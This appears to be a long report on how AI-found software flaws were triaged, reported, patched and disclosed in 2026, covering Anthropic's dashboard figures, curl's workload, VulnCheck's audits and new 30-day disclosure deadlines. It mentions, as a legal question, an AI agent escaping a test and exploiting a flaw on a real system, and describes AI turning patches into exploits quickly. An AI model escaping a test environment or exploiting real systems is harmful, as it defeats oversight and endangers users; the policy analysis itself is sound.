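Evaluators could also set a review date for each artifact when they store it. For an exploit, a sensible date would be some months after the patch, when the maintainer has confirmed the repair and most users have installed it. The named person would then delete the working code unless investigators still needed it. Evaluators should keep transcripts longer, since Anthropic found its January incident only in August, but they could remove the exploit code from the ordinary copies and keep one complete version in the isolated archive.

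## Triage, notification and repair, April to November 2026

An evaluator who keeps an exploit until the maintainer has fixed the flaw may have to keep it for a long time. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software to maintainers and knew of patches for only 629. Claude could find many flaws, but people still had to confirm, report and repair them.

### From candidate to patch

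"Candidate" is Anthropic's term for each distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces. As Anthropic described the process in May, one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, tries to reproduce the candidate and rates its severity. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainer.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company labels each report as the work of an AI system and includes a suggested patch if Claude has produced one. If the maintainer disagrees about the severity, Anthropic normally accepts the maintainer's rating.

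A finding is classed as acknowledged when the maintainer replies, and as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, with or without a reply. The maintainer may also publish an advisory, a public notice about the flaw. None of these counts measures how many users have installed the fix.

Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers without the outside check, as it did early on with Firefox. While three Anthropic researchers were confirming their first Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Anthropic reports that Mozilla then asked for everything in bulk. This was reasonable because Mozilla had paid security staff who could sort the reports faster than Anthropic could.

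In October, Anthropic opened this route to more projects with OSS Scanner, a free service modelled on OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. By then the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted all its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

### The dashboard in May and November

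The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them* and a copy of Anthropic's dashboard text that a reader posted to a mailing list the next day. The November figures come from the current dashboard.

| Step | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8% of candidates) | 6,376 (17%) |
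| Judged valid | 1,726 (91% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported after review | 467 (27% of those judged valid) | 1,862 (31%) |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6% of all reports) | 629 (12%) |

Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports by November, or 71%.

Anthropic reported about 31% of its 6,009 valid findings. It sent 5,087 reports in all, but 3,225 of them had skipped the outside review, so they don't count towards that share. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the rest. The 31% is a little too low, because some of the unreported findings are duplicates that don't need reporting. Dividing the 629 patches by the 3,635 acknowledgements would give a misleading patch rate, because some maintainers release a patch without replying.

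Human review is still the slowest step. Between the two dates, the number of candidates grew by 14,947, while the firms reviewed 4,476. At that pace they would need about three years to review the rest, even if Claude found nothing more. The direct route shortens Anthropic's queue by giving the checking to maintainers. The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

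Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. In May, Anthropic had given some reasons for the small number. It said that most reports were less than 90 days old and that it was probably missing fixes that maintainers had released without an advisory. It also conceded that maintainers were overloaded.

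The age of the reports no longer explains much of the shortfall in patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these may be duplicates or have undiscovered fixes, but overload is probably the main reason for the shortfall.

Maintainers seem to repair the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of an estimated 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only about 2% of the others. Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, so it understates how long repair takes.

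### Valid findings that nobody needs to fix

Anthropic counts a finding as valid if an outside firm confirms that the bug is real. This includes bugs that someone else has already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is almost impossible to reach or because the project never promised to resist that kind of attack. The firm decides before the maintainer has seen the report.

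On November 5 the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, received an email from OSS Scanner listing 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 of the findings as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

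Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which is close to the rate the outside firms find, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Other projects might have accepted more of them as vulnerabilities, because developers had already checked curl's code unusually well and the curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

An Anthropic researcher also used OSS Scanner to find a much more important bug, a memory error in curl that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. A maintainer who had stopped reading Anthropic's reports because most were trivial would have missed it. The team released the fix in October, a few weeks earlier than planned.

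Anthropic's own check of the scanner's findings was more favourable. According to The Geek, a Russian technology site, the company examined 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects, and judged that 85 met its standard for disclosure and one was false. Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low, so both results could be typical for the severity of the findings checked.

Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects' own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see. This is plausible, but ratings made without those rules are of limited use to maintainers deciding what to fix first.

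Duplicates make the totals harder to interpret. Anthropic's count of direct reports fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November, and its count of acknowledgements also fell. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting the many reports that duplicated its other findings, along with some findings it had withdrawn. But maintainers had already received the duplicates and may have spent time on each one.

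### VulnCheck's audits

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has repeatedly compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger, the list of hashes that commits Anthropic to each finding. On June 9 he found that the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 with advisories. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline unpublished, and another 168 would reach it within a month. Anthropic hadn't updated the ledger since launching it almost three weeks earlier.

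Garrity also estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to send all its candidates to maintainers at its pace so far. Many candidates will not deserve a report, which would shorten the time. But most of the early reports had skipped the outside review, so reviewing everything would take longer.

Other people can find and fix a flaw while it waits in the queue, and a report sent after the fix makes work for the maintainer without protecting anyone. By September Garrity had counted 18 published findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

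In his November update, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises, Garrity found 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, only 15 more than in September, and concluded that fixes had stalled. He is probably wrong, because the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. The ledger's 217 fixed findings and 4,866 reported ones add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reports, so the ledger probably still lists the other patched flaws as only reported. If so, the ledger is out of date, which is a fair criticism of a record meant to let outsiders check the company.

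Garrity also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the ledger's 7,349 entries, and questioned how Anthropic could claim that 94% of reviewed findings were valid. Anthropic counts duplicates as valid, so Garrity's counts are consistent with the 94% figure. But the 6,009 valid findings may represent considerably fewer separate flaws.

VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits if customers believe that the public information is unreliable. Garrity's posts end with an invitation to try the company's products. Still, he works from data that anyone can download, and his counts have been more useful than his interpretations.

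Anthropic hadn't replied to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the November article appeared, but it had conceded in October that its limited capacity to validate findings was holding it back. A week after the article, it said maintainers would get 30 more days before publication of serious flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

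### The load on maintainers

Large companies can assign more staff to repairs when reports increase. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes much of that speed to businesses fixing their own code. In open-source projects, a volunteer usually has to handle a report from a stranger.

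In May 2026, Stenberg reported in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each report, somebody had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and draft an advisory. Stenberg was worried about his colleagues, and he already worked more than 50 hours a week on curl himself, which had made his wife worry about his health.

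These reports came from many people using many AI tools, so Anthropic was responsible for only some of the load. They were mostly accurate, and the invented flaws that Stenberg had complained about in earlier years had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Accurate reports are harder to deal with because a maintainer can't dismiss them quickly. The reports were also very long, often hundreds of lines for a simple problem.

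The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a pause that Stenberg called the "summer of bliss". The pressure continued afterwards. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

On October 26, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess or fix them, while keeping high and critical ones private. Stenberg admits that attackers will have slightly longer to use the public flaws, but he saw no other way to keep up. The policy is a reasonable compromise for curl, whose maintainers can usually recognise a serious flaw quickly. It would be riskier for a project with less experienced maintainers, who might underrate a dangerous flaw and publish it before anyone had fixed it.

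### What has been tried

Anthropic's policy is to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings, except for flaws that attackers are already using. In May, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. But an agreement with Anthropic doesn't limit reports from others, and OSS Scanner still sent curl all 45 findings at once. Curl had signed up for the service, and Stenberg spread out the work himself by filing the reports over several days.

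Suggested patches save less time than one might expect. A few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the results, the team still hadn't dealt with 11 of the bugs. Good demonstrations of the flaws may help more, and he praised AI tools for producing them.

More money also became available in August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund consists of Claude credits, which can pay for scans and draft patches but not directly for a maintainer's time. Stenberg wanted companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could employ more developers. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its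 limits* similarly argued that a strategy of finding flaws is likely to fail if nobody looks after the projects that have to fix them.

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched the most ambitious remedy, Akrites, on June 25. The founding members of Akrites include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two banks, Citi and JPMorganChase. They share one security response team and one disclosure process, so a maintainer should hear from a single partner instead of several companies with conflicting patches. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, provided the initial funding. The foundation had also raised $12.5 million in grants from companies for open-source security, and it lists $2.5 million from Amazon Web Services for Alpha-Omega.

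If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and release fixes itself. The need for this was clear in the summer of 2026, when the security company runZero published seven flaws in FatFs, a file-handling library used in cameras, drones and industrial equipment. The library's maintainer didn't respond, so every manufacturer had to patch its own copy.

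Some open-source developers distrust the arrangement. In the mailing-list thread *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), Eli Schwartz blamed the AI and technology companies behind the Linux Foundation for putting users at risk. He had heard that Akrites would publish its own version of any project that fixed flaws too slowly. Wheeler (2026) replied by pointing to the promise in the launch announcement to return fixes to the original project. The announcement also limits the last-resort role to packages without an active maintainer. But the foundation didn't define "active", so it is unclear whether the term covers a volunteer who takes two months off, or a project that closes its inbox for July, as curl did.

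A single process will also help only if companies use it. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* reports that Chainguard, a founding member of Akrites, had announced Athena, a separate coalition with a similar purpose, less than two weeks before Akrites began. The best test of Akrites would be whether maintainers receive fewer duplicate reports and users install fixes sooner. An executive at JPMorganChase, another member, wanted to measure its success by the patches users had installed, which Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track.

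### Partners and outside coordinators

The companies in Project Glasswing, which used Mythos Preview to search their own systems, at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May. According to Quartz, partners may now share findings with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices. Anthropic said partners had originally asked for secrecy because they feared attracting attackers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, had argued that no contract should stop a company from warning others about an urgent risk.

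The new terms permit sharing but don't require it. Some large banks have passed findings to smaller banks that lack access to the model, but a small organisation still depends on a partner deciding to tell it.

Most of the flaws the partners find don't appear on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers only the company's own scans of open-source software. The broadcaster CNA reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's scans between April and October. The larger figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it or find out how many of those flaws the partners have fixed.

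If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator, a role that CERT/CC has filled since 1988. The company waits 30 days before doing this, but will wait only 15 for reports sent from January 2027. A coordinator may know another way to reach the maintainer or may warn companies that use the software. But by November, maintainers hadn't acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. Some of these were recent, but even half of them would be a lot of work for a coordinator that also receives reports from others.

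### What governments learn

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A flaw that an evaluator finds in a test doesn't trigger this duty. It is less clear whether the duty applies if an AI agent escapes from a test and uses the flaw on a real system, because the Act refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor".

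Chinese rules go further. Since 2021, they have required companies that supply software or hardware in China to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. A company that sells in China may therefore have to pass on a report from Anthropic long before it has a patch. The rules also restrict sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

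The ministry has pressed companies to report flaws early. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in the open-source logging tool Log4j and told its maintainers first, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months for not reporting the flaw to the government promptly. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in 2023 that the ministry shares the vulnerability reports it receives with bodies tied to China's main civilian intelligence agency.

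The United States has relied more on cooperation with companies. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter on disclosure policy, a presidential order called for a Treasury-led clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, due in early July. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos in May to find and patch flaws in government systems. Anthropic also lets its partners share findings with government agencies.

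Cooperation may not be entirely voluntary when the government can block a company's products. In June the US government used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days after their release. *Policy Pulse* reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 but warned that it could impose them again. No public evidence suggests that officials used this power to obtain unpatched flaws, but a company in Anthropic's position would find it hard to refuse a request for them.

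Any government that receives unpatched flaws can use them for defence or spying. When the United States government finds a flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret. The National Security Agency kept one Windows exploit, EternalBlue, for years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Unknown thieves published the exploit that April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the patch.

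A flaw disclosed by Anthropic is less valuable to a spy agency if the maintainer also has the report, since a patch could make it useless at any time. But when only 12% of reported flaws have a known patch, the agency could expect many of them to keep working for months. Governments rarely need the working exploit to protect their systems, so an evaluator can limit this risk by telling the maintainer first and giving governments only the details they do need, such as the product's name and a way to block the attack.

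## How long to wait before publishing, 2025 to 2026

A spy agency or criminal who knows about a secret flaw can use it until somebody releases a patch. If the finder publishes the details before then, other attackers learn about it too. For years the usual compromise was to wait about 90 days, as Project Zero did. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced plans to publish serious flaws after 30 days, mainly because AI systems make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

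### The policies before November 2026

In June 2025, OpenAI published its policy for disclosing flaws that its staff and AI systems find in other people's software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left the timing of publication open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which developers might need longer to fix. Under the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it privately to the vendor or maintainer. OpenAI then usually publishes the details only if the recipient agrees.

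It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if it can't reach the vendor or if the vendor hasn't tried hard enough to fix the problem. It can also tell a government response team instead of the public. These exceptions cover most cases of neglect, but a vendor can't tell from them how long it has to fix a flaw. Before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers also let vendors set the timing, and some vendors never fixed the flaws. Open-ended timing therefore suits overloaded volunteers better than large companies that can afford to fix a flaw but don't want to.

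In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor, while keeping its 90-day deadline. Each notice names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline. Tim Willis of Project Zero said the notices were meant to help companies that build on other companies' products. For example, a chip maker may fix its software quickly, but phone owners remain exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in its own update. A phone maker that sees a notice knows to ask the chip maker about the fix.

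Willis argued that the notices wouldn't help attackers because they contained no technical details. That was reasonable in 2025, when finding a flaw in a named product still took a lot of skilled work, but it is less convincing now. Project Zero's public list of these notices, *Reporting Transparency*, includes two 2026 reports about Apple's image software. Someone with a capable model could take that as a hint about where to search. Leaving out the product's name would remove the hint, but also most of the notice's value to other companies.

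Anthropic's first policy, which still applies to flaws it reports before 2027, gives maintainers 90 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic waits another 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic promised to open its April hashes within 135 days, the sum of these two periods.

### What changed in November

Project Zero was the first to announce a change. On November 13, its researcher Natalie Silvanovich wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. The wait will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

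In the first stage, vendors that release a patch before day 60 gain time before the details come out, and those that patch after day 60 lose time. A vendor that releases a patch on day 47 used to have until day 77 and now has until day 90. One that releases a patch on day 83 used to have until day 113 and now also has until day 90, which leaves users only a week to install it. Under the 30-day rule that follows, almost all vendors will have less time than they used to.

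This resembles the team's 2020 rule, which it dropped after a year. According to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, Willis said then that vendors hadn't become noticeably faster at writing patches, and he already hoped to lower the deadlines gradually. Any improvement this time will probably have to come from the shorter deadlines, since the team has already tried this way of counting days.

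Vendors also lose the 14-day extension, as Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) notes. By Project Zero's (2019) figures, updated in July 2025, the team would have published 15% of flaws unfixed without extensions, instead of 3%, if vendors had worked at the same pace, though some would presumably have worked faster.

Project Zero set strict publication dates partly to save work. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It often had to negotiate with a vendor about whether a flaw counted as fixed, which was especially difficult when the code wasn't public. The team will still report whether a fix exists, but it will publish on the same date either way.

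Three days after Silvanovich's post, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a 30-day deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws and a 45-day deadline for all others. The new deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic reports on or after January 1, 2027. A serious flaw reported on December 31 could stay secret until March 31, while one reported the next day could become public on January 31.

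| Situation | OpenAI, 2025 policy | Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor has no patch | No fixed date | Publishes after 30 days, or 45 if the flaw is less severe | Publishes after 30 days |
| The vendor needs slightly longer | Open-ended | May allow 14 more days if the vendor is making progress | No extension |
| The vendor has released a patch | Usually publishes only with consent | Usually waits 30 days before giving full details | Still publishes on day 30 |
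| Attackers are already using the flaw | May publish | Allows seven days, and sometimes seven more | Follows Google's separate policy of seven days |
| The maintainer doesn't answer | May publish or tell a response team | Contacts an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | Publishes on day 30 |
| The system is hard to update | Open-ended | Agrees a timetable with the vendor | Makes rare exceptions |

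When a flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic tries to inform every maintainer before publishing, since the first project to release a patch could reveal the same flaw in the others. Infosecurity Magazine's examples of hard-to-update systems are critical infrastructure and systems whose flaws require a change to a technical standard. A power company may be unable to restart its equipment within a month, however quickly the vendor writes a patch.

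The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports to maintainers without an outside check. Its own staff may have reviewed some of these, but the deadlines could apply to only a minority of the reports it sends. Excluding unreviewed findings means maintainers don't face a deadline for every false alarm, but they also don't know when, or whether, those findings will become public.

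### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw independently. Two studies from 2017, before AI systems were good at finding flaws, tried to measure how often such rediscovery happened.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied just over 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The underlying flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, and about 5.7% of the flaws in a collection became public within a year.

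In a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports in the records of more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws were found again by someone else within a year. Android's rate was higher, at about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

The rates differ partly because the researchers studied different flaws. RAND's sample came from skilled specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret, while the Harvard team studied popular products that many people were searching at once. Both studies also missed some rediscoveries, because RAND couldn't see what other secret groups had found and people mostly stop reporting a flaw after a patch comes out.

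The length of the wait matters more when rediscovery is common. If other people find a flaw at a constant average rate of *r* times a year, the chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* days is

1 − exp(−*rT*/365),

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. RAND's figure of 5.7% within a year corresponds to *r* = 0.0587, which gives a 1.4% chance in 90 days. If half of all flaws had a second finder within a year, *r* would be 0.693. The chance would then be 15.7% in 90 days and 5.5% in 30. This second rate is only an illustration, because nobody has published a measured rate for flaws found by AI.

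These percentages alone don't show that a 30-day deadline is better. Publishing a flaw without a patch reveals it to attackers while users are still unprotected, so the shorter deadline helps only if it leads enough vendors to release patches sooner.

To estimate roughly how many vendors must patch faster for a 30-day deadline to protect users better than a 90-day one, suppose that every vendor given 90 days releases its patch on day 90. With a 30-day deadline, some vendors release on day 30, while the others still take until day 90 and leave users exposed to a public flaw for 60 days. Suppose also that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker, and that attackers can use published details immediately.

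At *r* = 0.693, each vendor that speeds up spares its users an average of 6.4 days on which an attacker would have known about the flaw, while each vendor that misses the deadline adds 53.6 such days. The shorter deadline therefore reduces the total only if more than 89% of vendors meet it.

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Chance within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Share of vendors that must patch by day 30 |
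|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% within a year (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 99% |
| 20% within a year (top of the Harvard range) | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 96% |
| Half within a year (illustration) | 5.5% | 10.8% | 15.7% | 89% |
| Seven finds a year on average (illustration) | 44% | 68% | 82% | 33% |

The last column is only a rough guide. Many people who rediscover a flaw are honest, so the shares should be higher. But publication also lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off a feature, and attackers may need time to use what they read, both of which would lower the shares. At the rediscovery rates from 2017, though, a 30-day deadline would be worthwhile only if nearly every vendor met it, so the case for it depends on AI having raised the rate a great deal.

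The rediscovery rate is also unlikely to be constant. If people had kept rediscovering Android flaws at the pace of the first 90 days, about 60% of the flaws would have been rediscovered within a year, three times the top of the Harvard team's overall range. Rediscoveries may cluster soon after the first discovery because several people are examining the same new code or using the same new tool. If so, a 30-day deadline would prevent fewer rediscoveries than the formula suggests, because many would happen in the first month.

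### Duplicate finds in 2026

Anthropic says it has seen more rediscovery as AI models have improved. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the company's reasoning at length, but the quotation contains no figure. The other public evidence is mostly individual cases.

In April, security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let an online store's customers complete purchases without paying. He learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* also relays his account of a staff member who sorts such reports. This person said that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days.

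At that pace, someone else would almost certainly find the same flaw within 30 days, so a 30-day deadline would offer little more protection than a 90-day one. The store needed to fix the flaw within days. But people are more likely to write about a flaw that drew an unusual number of duplicate reports than about one that nobody else found, and a mistake in a shop's checkout is probably easier to notice than one deep inside an operating system.

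In late April, a security team published a severe flaw in the Linux kernel that it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed to keep another kernel flaw secret for five days while the organisations that distribute Linux prepared patches. Within hours, other people published the same kind of flaw, which they had found independently. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Publication of the first flaw had probably encouraged people to look for similar ones.

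Details of a flaw can also leak before the agreed date. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that this happened in October and November with flaws in PHP and Java, two widely used programming languages. The security firm Calif was handling both. PHP's developers had to release their patch early, and the Java patches came out on the afternoon that Calif announced the leak. A shorter wait leaves less time for leaks, but the pressure to prepare a patch quickly may also mean that more people know the details and could leak them.

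Anthropic could replace much of this guesswork with data, since maintainers have replied to most of its reports. It could publish how many of these flaws somebody else had already reported, and how many days apart the reports were. It would need to exclude duplicates found by its own models, because two Claude models searching the same code are not independent finders.

### Whether AI-found flaws need an embargo

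Some maintainers have considered giving up embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy before a flaw becomes public. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that an AI system had found, and to stop handling such flaws in private.

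Stanley also worried that AI companies train models on what their users type. If a maintainer asked a chatbot for help with a secret flaw, the details might later reach another user. Greg Dahlman (2026), replying in the same thread, thought this probably wouldn't matter much during an embargo. The mailing lists where Linux distributors share secret flaws allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than a company needs to train a new model.

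Another participant went further than Stanley and argued that people should treat any flaw found by AI as already public. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, offered some support for this in the same thread. He said his team was seeing independent groups that used language models report the same flaw before its embargo had ended, though he didn't say how often.

Dahlman objected that "found by AI" covers very different searches. A flaw that a small free model finds on a home computer is probably available to anyone who looks, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find is not. He also warned that dropping embargoes wouldn't produce patches faster, and that it would interrupt maintainers more often and force them to treat every report as an emergency.

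His objection is convincing. Even if there is a 44% chance that someone else will find a flaw within a month, secrecy still protects users in more than half of cases. Giving up secrecy makes sense for minor flaws, as curl has done, because attackers gain little from reading about them. For a severe flaw, a few days of secrecy can let a maintainer release the patch and the warning together.

### From patch to exploit

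Attackers can compare a program's versions before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take skilled work. RAND found that a private group it studied needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, although the group had no patches to study.

AI systems have made it much faster to turn a security patch into an exploit. Anand downloaded a set of security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and wrote a working exploit in 30 minutes with help from a language model. An experienced specialist would once have needed days. Silvanovich now assumes that attackers need no time, which she calls a "reasonable, though imperfect, model".

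The half-hour exploit is a single result from an expert working with open source code, and many exploits will take longer. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview known Linux flaws in April, one exploit took the model most of a day, and it failed to exploit some of the flaws. Commercial programs are harder to compare because their source code is usually secret. But even if an exploit takes a full day, few organisations can install a patch that quickly.

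Silvanovich of Project Zero thinks holding back the details after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can learn them from the patch. Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that more users can install the update.

Anthropic's wait is probably useful for obscure software, where few attackers will study each patch. For a web browser or an operating system, the wait may protect very little, and it makes checking for the vulnerability harder for defenders. As soon as the patch is ready, an evaluator could publish a description of the flaw and a way to block attacks, but keep the working exploit private for longer. Calif did something similar with the Java flaw, publishing an explanation but holding back its exploits for particular applications.

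The disagreement matters most to organisations that install updates on a schedule. If a vendor releases a patch on day 20 and Project Zero publishes the details on day 30, about a third of organisations that update monthly will have installed it by then, assuming their update days are evenly spread. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys warned that monthly patching is now slower than disclosure.

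Many organisations could update more often, but some need weeks to check that a patch won't break their systems. Silvanovich wants vendors to plan for these cases by finding other ways to protect users, such as temporarily disabling the faulty part of a program. With the Java flaw, administrators who couldn't update immediately could switch off the affected feature at startup, but not every flaw has such an easy workaround.

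### The objection from maintainers

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told critics and supporters of the change that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". The workload is growing. By November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,000 newly found vulnerabilities that year, more than twice the total for 2025. Its head of disclosure, Josh Bressers, said security teams were well past the point where they could simply patch faster.

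The vendors that Project Zero consulted had three main concerns about an immediate change. It could expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their repair process. Vendors might put Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws reported by others. Some might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Milenkovic called this a fair response but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

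Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still had some short-term value, so Project Zero gave vendors almost 14 months to prepare for the 30-day rule. Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks, which left them much less time to hire people or change how they release software. So little time is hard to justify for small projects.

Silvanovich also pointed out on social media that volunteers were already fast enough. She wrote that every flaw Project Zero had reported to a volunteer project in 2026 was fixed within 30 days, except one that took 31. She didn't give the number of flaws, but this is good evidence that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline when they receive a few serious, well-written reports, often with help on the patch.

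It is much weaker evidence about large batches. Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported by November, a lower share than any in the last column of the table above. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because some of those reports were recent and the new deadlines won't apply to unreviewed findings. But if maintainers fix reviewed flaws at a similar rate, Anthropic will either publish many unfixed flaws or make many exceptions.

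Anthropic has promised to keep sending instructions with each report and, where possible, a patch or another way to block attacks. The pace of reports it agrees on with each project probably matters more than the deadline. Anthropic could combine the two by starting the 30 days when the maintainer agrees to take the next report, although flaws that are easy to find shouldn't wait in a queue.

### Severity and ease of discovery

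Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero will therefore use the same deadline for everything it reports.

Silvanovich's premise is mostly right, although attackers search hardest for severe flaws. But the urgency of a repair depends on the harm a flaw could cause as well as the chance that attackers will find it. A maintainer with time for only one repair should fix a flaw that lets attackers take control of a server before one that crashes a program, even if attackers are equally likely to find both. Project Zero can ignore differences in harm more safely than Anthropic can because it reports only flaws with serious effects. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may leave some minor flaws unfixed and may treat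 low-quality reports differently.

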